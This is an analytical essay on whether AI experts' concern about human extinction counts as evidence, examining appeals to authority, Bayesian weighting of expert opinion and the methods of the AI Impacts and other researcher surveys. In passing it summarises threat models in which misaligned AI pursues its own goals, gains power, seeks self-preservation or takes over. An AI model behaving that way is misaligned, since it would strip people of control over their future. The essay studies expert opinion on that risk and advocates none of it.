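# Do AI experts worry about human extinction? The argument from expert concern and its critics

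## The argument, and the objection that it appeals to authority

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause the death of all humans. Researchers usually group it with severe disempowerment, a similarly grave outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a write-up of opinion polls on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a typical wording: how likely was very advanced AI to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered"? A person's answer to such a question is informally called their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster.

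The concern is mostly about future systems, in particular superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list from the research group AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers, begins with a well-known argument. According to this argument, developers will build systems that pursue goals on their own, but will fail at alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. These systems will be competent enough to gain power, and will then steer the future against human interests. Critics dispute each step, and newcomers are poorly placed to judge who is right, so introductions to the subject often point to what the experts think.

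*Experts are highly concerned*, by the specialists and volunteers at AISafety.info, is a clear example of the argument from expert concern. It addresses a reader who wonders whether technically informed people have examined the case for AI risk and found it legitimate, and who might fairly dismiss it as science fiction if they had not. It answers that they have, citing first the leaders of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. These are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of xAI. It then cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, academics with less commercial interest in AI. The page concedes that many disagree, including the leading AI scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, but describes worry about the risk as "a very mainstream position". *What is AI Extinction Risk?*,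 by the campaign group ControlAI, makes much the same argument, citing scientists, Nobel laureates and chief executives.

### Four premises

The argument from expert concern is that extinction risk from AI deserves to be taken seriously because many AI experts take it seriously. It has four premises.

1. These people are experts on the question.
2. They report serious concern.
3. Their reports are sincere and reasonably representative of expert opinion.
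4. Such concern is evidence of real danger.

The second premise is easy to document, but critics have met the third with a charge of bad faith. Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) described experts who regard the warnings as a cynical ploy to hype current products and distract regulators from existing harms. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, a researcher likewise called the industry's warnings a "distraction technique" that draws attention to hypothetical machines and away from the companies' own decisions.

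AISafety.info replies that companies rarely benefit from saying their products can cause huge harm, so sincere belief is the simpler explanation. This is only partly convincing, because a warning that some future product could overpower humanity also advertises how powerful the company expects its technology to become. The timing is better evidence of sincerity, since Altman in 2015 called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. The charge also has much less force against academics.

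A separate problem is whether the surveyed experts represent AI researchers in general. AISafety.info cites a survey in which alignment specialists gave a median probability of 30% to an existential disaster from misaligned AI. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports that the organiser wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. The organiser advised caution, partly because people's views may have affected whether they answered. Even if everyone had replied, the sample would have been skewed, because people who make a career of preventing a catastrophe presumably think it reasonably likely. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

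### Weak, middle and strong readings

The argument can support three different conclusions, which need different evidence.

On the weak reading, some leading experts are worried, so the subject deserves a hearing. A modest number of well-qualified, sincere people can establish this, even if their colleagues disagree. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning signed by lab founders and prominent academics in 2023, fits this reading. Its organisers wanted to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously. The statement calls for making extinction risk a global priority and gives no probability. Bengio took a similar position in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, available on openparliament.ca. He said that nobody can predict what will happen, that researchers disagree about the scenarios, and that policy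 should guard against the catastrophic ones.

On the middle reading, the typical researcher gives the risk a probability too large to ignore. Showing this requires a survey with a sound sample and neutral questions, not just a list of famous names, however long. AI Impacts puts the medians for several expert groups at roughly 0.4% to 5%. The claim also depends on a judgement about which probabilities are too large to ignore, which no survey of AI researchers can settle.

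The strong reading is that experts agree the danger is high. This requires high estimates and little spread between them. One reader commenting on the AI Impacts list observed that a 5% figure is plainly not an argument that extinction is likely, only that it is possible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) went further and reported that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. If so, the strong reading fails, although the middle one could survive, because a researcher can deny that danger is imminent and still give extinction a few percent over several decades. Nor does giving extinction some probability make it a person's main worry, a difference that matters for surveys such as the one in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

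AISafety.info's list of names supports the weak reading well. The phrase "very mainstream" suggests something closer to the middle reading, and a list of names is the wrong kind of evidence for that.

### The objection from authority

The most common objection to the argument is that it appeals to authority. The strongest version of this objection concerns the first and fourth premises. AI researchers know how to build and train models, but whether those models end humanity also depends on how companies deploy them, how governments respond and what other technologies appear. Researchers get little practice at predicting these things in a machine learning career.

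Some people who are worried about extinction accept much of this. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no established field of experts exists for forecasting transformative AI (AI powerful enough to bring about a radically different future). The relevant questions involve neuroscience, economic history and the philosophy of probability. Karnofsky compared relying only on AI developers to relying on oil extraction companies to forecast climate change, since they have part of the picture but forecasting is a different activity from building. Karnofsky was discussing when such AI might arrive. Whether it would then destroy humanity also depends on questions about politics and conflict, so the shortage of relevant experts is probably worse there.

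The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more strongly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, people would ask for the evidence. Forecasters can normally justify a probability with records of similar past cases, as insurers do, with a physical model, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes, or with their own record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no adequate theory, and that skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to it. They conclude that estimates of extinction risk are guesses, and that governments need reasons they can explain to the public.

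*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a physician reads a medical scan better than an eight-year-old does but may be no better at predicting an apocalypse. The essay recommends judging the argument on its merits and ignoring the credentials of whoever makes it.

The comparison is weaker than it seems. A physician has no special knowledge of apocalypses, but AI researchers have expertise relevant to the technical part of the case for AI danger. Their opinions should count for more than a layperson's on whether developers can find out what goals a trained system has, and on whether a method that works on today's models would work on much more capable ones. But their opinions should carry much less weight on how states would behave in a crisis. How much this partial mismatch of expertise matters depends on which steps of the argument a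 reader doubts.

Judging the argument directly is also harder than it sounds. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) calls a statement "esoteric" when a novice cannot check whether it is true, and he expects such statements to make up much of any expert's case. A novice who tries to judge the argument without relying on experts may end up judging how well someone presents it.

### When deferring to experts is a fallacy

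Logic textbooks long treated the appeal to expert opinion as a fallacy. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied argumentation, considered it a reasonable form of argument that further information can defeat. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) explains that if a source is an expert in a subject and asserts something within it, a listener may tentatively accept the assertion. The appeal becomes fallacious when someone treats the expert as infallible. *Exploring appeals to modesty* describes a related abuse that goes back to John Locke, in which a speaker insists that it would be immodest to question an expert at all.

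Walton lists six questions a listener can ask. How credible is the expert? Is the claim within the expert's field? What exactly did the expert assert? Is the expert personally trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Does evidence support the assertion? Good answers strengthen the argument, which can be suspended if a question goes unanswered.

The argument from expert concern does well on the first question, because Hinton and Bengio clearly understand neural networks. It does only moderately well on the second, for the reasons Karnofsky gives. Writers often go wrong on the third by citing the 2023 statement as if its signatories had called extinction likely. The dispute over hype concerns trustworthiness, and the dissent of LeCun and Ng concerns agreement. The sixth question requires examining the arguments themselves, which Narayanan and Kapoor think lack adequate support.

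Walton also borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock that limits what the objection can achieve. Suppose an object looks red, and an observer then learns that a red light is shining on it. The observer loses a reason to think the object is red but gains no reason to think it is another colour. Similarly, if the objection from authority succeeds, it removes one reason to believe in the danger without showing that AI is safe.

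Moti Mizrahi does not accept Walton's moderate position. He holds that appeals to expert opinion are inherently weak because experts do only slightly better than chance. Walton answers that a listener should question experts and need not choose between trusting and dismissing them.

### How much should expert concern move a reader?

Walton's questions help readers decide what to check in an appeal to expert opinion, but not how far to change their minds. Goldman, in his treatment of testimony, measures this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the expert opinions if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is false.

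A reader who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment starts with odds of 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, the reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. If the observed expert concern is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds become 2 to 99, or about 2%. If it is twenty times as likely, the odds become 20 to 99, or about 17%. The table gives the results for other starting points.

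| Starting probability | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

Most of the disagreement over expert concern is about this ratio. Someone who regards the warnings as marketing thinks companies would issue them even if AI were safe, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about selection has the same effect, because the field attracts people who believe AI can change the world, and they will readily imagine the change going badly. If experts have no skill at this kind of forecast, they are about as likely to hold their opinions if AI is safe as if it is dangerous.

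Other facts raise the ratio. Hinton left Google to speak about the danger, and Bengio, who had not been concerned before, changed position in 2023, as AISafety.info recounts in *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* Concern is harder to explain away when it is surprising or requires a sacrifice. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. If money normally pulls people towards reassuring conclusions, a developer's warning deserves some extra weight, unless the warning is good for business.

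Nobody has measured the ratio, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The evidence also includes the sceptics, so a reader who counts the views of Hinton and Bengio but leaves out those of LeCun and Ng will estimate the risk too high.

### Opinions that copy one another

It is tempting to let each additional expert raise the ratio further. Goldman shows when this is a mistake. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing it. The ratio for both together is

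P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The first fraction measures the strength of the evidence from X's opinion alone, and the second measures how much Y's agreement adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

The effect can be large. Suppose five experts are each twice as likely to voice concern if the danger is real as if it is not. If they reached their views independently, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, and the reader who started at 1% should move to about 24%. If four of them copied the fifth, the ratio is still 2, and the reader should move only to about 2%.

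Experts can talk to each other and still form independent views. Someone who hears the case for AI danger from a colleague, looks hard for flaws and then accepts it adds evidence, because they might have rejected a bad argument. But a signature on a one-sentence statement does not show whether the signatory did this. Published estimates can also overlap. Hinton's public figure is lower than his private one because he allows for colleagues who disagree, so averaging it with theirs counts their views twice. The same caution applies to sceptics, who may also be repeating one another.

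Philosophers still dispute how much weight agreement should carry. Zach Barnett argues that it depends on whether one could have predicted the agreement. If twenty people were certain to agree, their shared belief is no better evidence than the belief of one of them. That weakens the evidence from the survey of alignment specialists, whose concern was largely predictable, and strengthens the evidence from converts such as Bengio. In *When experts disagree*, Coady shares Goldman's doubts about simply counting how many experts hold a view. But he thinks the principle about non-independent opinions is false in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

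The experts' evidence can also overlap with the reader's. Someone who has already worked through the arguments that persuaded Bengio has much of his evidence, and should give his conclusion less weight than they otherwise would. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* overstates this point, writing that expert opinion is an argument for people who are not well informed, and for everyone else "basically turns into an authority fallacy". A researcher may know things about how AI systems behave that even a well-read outsider does not.

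## How likely researchers think extinction is, and whether the survey answers can be trusted

The middle reading of the argument from expert concern needs evidence about the typical researcher. The best-known evidence comes from surveys that Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, October 2025) reports that in all three years the median respondent gave a 5% chance that highly advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction.

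### How the 2023 survey worked

The 2023 survey targeted everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Its organisers found email addresses for 20,066 authors, but about 1,600 of the addresses did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML and drew 738 responses.

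The organisers designed much of the survey to limit non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. However, it named some of the organisers and linked to their earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

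The organisers also looked for framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. They wrote several versions of many questions and assigned them to respondents at random, so that each version went to a similar group of people. A large difference between the groups' answers must therefore come from the wording. Because each version went to only some of the respondents, many questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers. Some critics mistook these low counts for skipped questions, but 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey.

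### The answers on extinction

Two questions covered outcomes like extinction. In the first, about overall impact, all respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The second question, near the end of the survey, was about extinction or severe disempowerment, and each respondent received one of three versions. The table combines figures from the journal article and from AI Impacts' page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which gives the exact wordings.

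| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad effects, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome, from human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same outcome, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

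The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median, or middle value, is 5%. The mean is about 16%, mostly because of the last two answers. The median therefore better describes the typical researcher.

The median rose to 10% for the version about control because of a small shift in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, and very few answers to the general version fell between 5% and 10%. The share giving at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, which was just enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The increase is still odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey.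 Perhaps naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine.

Still, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. On average, respondents gave an extremely good outcome a 23% chance and an extremely bad one a 9% chance. Yet 48% of the optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In a separate question, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Evidently, a researcher can think popular fears are confused without ruling out disaster.

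### Whether worried researchers were likelier to answer

Objections to the surveys can cast doubt on the exact median estimate of 5%, or on the looser claim that most AI researchers do not dismiss the risk. The middle reading depends mainly on the looser claim, so it could still be right if the true median were 2% or 3%.

Non-response bias is an obvious worry because 85% of the people invited did not reply. On the overall-impact question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That is about 1,570 people, or between 8% and 9% of the researchers the invitation reached. How well the 58% figure represents everyone invited depends on how similar the non-respondents' views are to those of the respondents.

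Respondents who gave at least 5% outnumbered the rest by about 1.4 to 1. If researchers with that level of concern were also 1.4 times as likely to take part, the two groups would be equally large among everyone invited, and any stronger bias would put the true median below 5%. Response rates did differ by roughly this much between some kinds of researcher. Those with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers criticisms of the method, argues that massive bias is unlikely, but a moderate bias would be enough to lower the median a little.

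The best evidence against even a moderate bias comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had at most discussed it a few times, and their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. Interest in the subject is unlikely to have drawn them to a survey that took about 16 minutes, especially since the invitation offered $50 and did not mention the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought about these impacts "a great deal", so committed worriers are too few to produce the result.

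Some sceptics deliberately stayed away. AI Impacts counted 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering any questions. Even if all of them would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would fall only from 58% to about 49%. Other differences in response suggest that the survey may understate concern. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did gave a higher median estimate, of 10%.

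Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation, and suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. Senior researchers did respond less often, but their opinions were similar. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of people with at least twenty years in their field. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She is right about this, so the results describe authors at technical venues, not everyone who studies AI.

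Non-response bias could well have raised the median by a few percentage points, but it is much less likely to have made it falsely appear that most researchers take the risk seriously. At least 64% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above zero. If most of the invited researchers actually saw no chance of such outcomes, those who saw some chance must have been at least 1.8 times as likely to respond, even though the invitation did not reveal the topic.

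### Whether the questions were leading

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

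This is true of only one of the four questions in the table, the one about overall impact. The three questions about extinction or severe disempowerment do not include the assumption, so a respondent who thinks such machines will never exist could answer 0%. The assumption therefore cannot explain why the medians for those three questions are as high as they are. The overall-impact question also had the lowest mean and the smallest share of answers of 10% or more, though this may be partly because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

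Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. The general version of the question does leave these details out. But compared with that version, the median answer was higher when the question named a broad cause, human inability to control AI, and the same when it set a time limit of 100 years. Vagueness therefore does not seem to have inflated the answers, although it may well have made them less carefully considered.

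Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replied that such surveys are easy to fund without pleasing anyone, and that much of the money was spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The organisers also registered their analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so readers can check them.

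Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not ask them to justify their numbers. AI Impacts largely agrees and calls the results rough estimates. It replies that people had often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that even guesses can disprove this. That reply supports the claim that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, but it gives no reason to rely on the figure of 5%.

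### How far the wording changes the numbers

The surveys contain evidence that researchers' forecasts are unstable. One group of respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, and another estimated when full automation of labour would be, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys.

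*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, lists some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem more distant. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility. Grace and colleagues do not know which of these explanations, if any, is correct.

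Changing the answer format also had a large effect. Some respondents estimated the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that framing effects like these are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the combined forecasts. If the wording of a question can move researchers' dates for full automation by decades, their 5% chance of extinction is not a precise estimate. There is less doubt about the rough size of the estimates, because all four questions about extinction and similar outcomes gave medians of 5% or 10%. However, all four asked for percentages, and a different format might have produced different answers.

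### When people answer in odds

An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) suggests that a question's format could change the answers enormously. They gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the probability of AI causing extinction in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given to another form of the question. A full six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, would reduce 5% to 1 in 20 million.

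If AI researchers reacted the same way, that would cast doubt on the looser claim as well as the exact figure. People who write 5% on a form but would accept 1 in 20 million when reminded of lightning may not really believe the risk is large enough to matter.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or much more, and it is hard to believe that someone who answers 50% means a tiny number. And if seeing other examples of small probabilities usually lowered estimates, people who had thought more about the subject should have given lower figures, but their median was higher, at 9% against 5%.

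The last of these replies is weaker than the others, because people who are already worried tend to think about the subject more. The first two are persuasive against the idea that respondents meant a tiny probability and expressed it badly. But they leave open the possibility that many respondents had no settled belief and would have given a very different number in a different format. The lightning example may itself have distorted answers by suggesting that a figure of that size was expected. Grace knows of only one observation of the effect, in people without special knowledge of AI. The obvious next step is to ask AI researchers the odds version of the question. Until someone does, the possible effect of format remains the most serious doubt about what the survey answers mean.

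### Extinction or disempowerment

Three questions in the 2023 survey combined extinction with severe disempowerment, and a fourth mentioned extinction only as an example. AI Impacts chose this broader wording to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived. Newspapers summarised the results as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, although the survey did not ask about extinction on its own.

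AI Impacts lists this among the survey's real limitations. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the probability. The 5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how likely researchers think human extinction from AI is. Their median for extinction alone could be far lower, and many of them may consider it negligible. The survey does show that most respondents saw a real chance of some permanent catastrophe, which is enough to support the middle reading if that reading covers both outcomes.

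### Answers from October 2023

These figures are three years old. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but it does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026.

The earlier surveys are a poor guide to what a new one would find. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, even as the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Adding new venues in 2023 does not seem to explain the change, since respondents who had published at the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the full sample.

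Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so the contrast is at most a hint that opinion has shifted. A preference for slower development also doesn't show how likely a person thinks extinction is.

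## Which experts, and what worries them most

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or severe disempowerment. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk, the danger of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction, as their greatest worry about AI. These results are compatible because the first measures how likely researchers think such an outcome is, and the second measures how many worry about it most.

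O'Donovan's team at University College London took researchers' names from AI papers posted to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. In summer 2024 they emailed 99,516 of these researchers, offering no payment, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote a reply to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, placing each in up to three.

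No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. Two closely related worries, alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), had their own categories. The three figures add up to 8.4%, but this may count some people twice, since a reply about losing control of AI and then dying out could fit two categories. The share who raised at least one of the three worries is therefore between 4.0% and 8.4%.

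Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in the Responsible AI UK article that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. But combining categories also raises the totals for other worries, with nearly 25% of replies mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

### How both results can be true

A researcher who builds tools for detecting fake videos might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and be almost certain that fake videos will mislead voters this year. If asked for her greatest worry, she could honestly write "misinformation", because the harm is already happening and she can do something about it. That answer is consistent with writing 5% when asked for the probability of extinction.

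A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which arguably should outweigh any worry about fake videos. People may not worry in proportion to expected deaths, or a respondent may have written 5% only because the survey required a number. The low ranking of existential risk gives some reason to suspect that many survey probabilities are not firmly held beliefs, but it cannot show which explanation is right.

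Other experts also rank AI risks differently by concern than by severity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth for severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, while everyone could choose top concerns from the whole list.

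O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. AI Impacts defends its survey by saying that even rough guesses can show whether people in the field take extinction seriously. The newer survey is limited in this respect because it let respondents choose only one worry, so it cannot show how many would have put extinction second.

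The two teams also calculate response rates differently. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed replies from only 4.3% of the people they invited. The AI Impacts survey's 15% leaves out failed email addresses. Including them lowers the rate to about 14%, roughly three times O'Donovan's 4.3%. Non-response bias is therefore at least as serious a problem for O'Donovan's newer survey, although nobody knows which way it would push the result.

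Researchers who worry most about something other than extinction can still be concerned about the pace of AI development. In the same survey, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

### How estimates vary between groups

The median estimate depends heavily on which experts are asked. The table includes superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, who answered the same questions as AI specialists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

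| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, with no time limit | 5% |
| 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, with no time limit | 10% |
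| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| 44 researchers on long-term AI risk, 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what their deployers want | 30% |

AISafety.info cites the 30% in the last row as the figure for alignment researchers. The question did not mention extinction, and the future could be drastically worse than it might have been even if everyone survived. The survey's organiser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. He sent the survey directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at five other organisations to pass it on. The median answer was 70% among respondents who gave MIRI as their employer and 26% among those at OpenAI.

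The survey of 75 researchers took place at about the same time and drew on several of the same organisations, yet its median was only 10%. That is surprising, because its definition of a catastrophe also covered deliberate misuse of AI. One possible reason is that respondents chose from a list of probabilities, fourteen of them below 10%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Even among specialists, who is asked and how the question is put can change the median threefold.

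The 59 leaders answered in February 2026, before the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, so even a group selected for its concern did not agree on the size of the danger. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment much more likely. The leaders' priorities did not depend only on their probabilities. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the field to devote more effort to the danger of people using AI to seize power, while the group as a whole leaned slightly, on average, towards devoting less effort to takeover by misaligned AI.

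Groups that work on the risk of human extinction from AI are useful for learning what people conclude after years of such work, but the work attracts people who are already worried.

### Frontier labs and universities

Researchers at frontier labs also tend to see the future differently from academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, and nine were academics. The interviews covered the automation of AI research and a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an ever faster rate, but not the probability of extinction.

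Twenty of the 25 placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many feared that it would speed up every other danger and leave society too little time to adapt. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to such automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that growth would become explosive.

The interviewees gave several reasons for the divide. One former lab employee said people in the labs had repeatedly seen sceptical predictions fail. Others said their managers encouraged discussion of these scenarios. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said a colleague who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some academics may therefore keep their worries to themselves. But researchers who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, and labs have a financial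 reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

Lab employees have relevant knowledge that outsiders lack, because they work with systems before release. By July 2026, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 of their employees. This makes the labs' predictions about automation look more plausible than they did at the time of the interviews, but it does not show that the labs are right about what would follow.

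O'Donovan and colleagues instead propose that people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. The interviews seem to suggest the opposite, though this depends on who counts as close. In O'Donovan's sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Karanam found that the share naming existential risk was similar in academia and industry. The important divide may therefore be between frontier labs and everyone else, since most companies that employ AI researchers do not build the most capable models.

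This finding is tentative because it rests on only 25 interviews. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through papers on intelligence explosions or through personal contacts, so the interviewees had probably thought about the subject more than most of their peers.

### Whether learning about the risk makes researchers worry

Sceptical researchers might be unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated.

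Field also asked how well respondents knew certain AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. 63% had never heard of the term or knew it only by name. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

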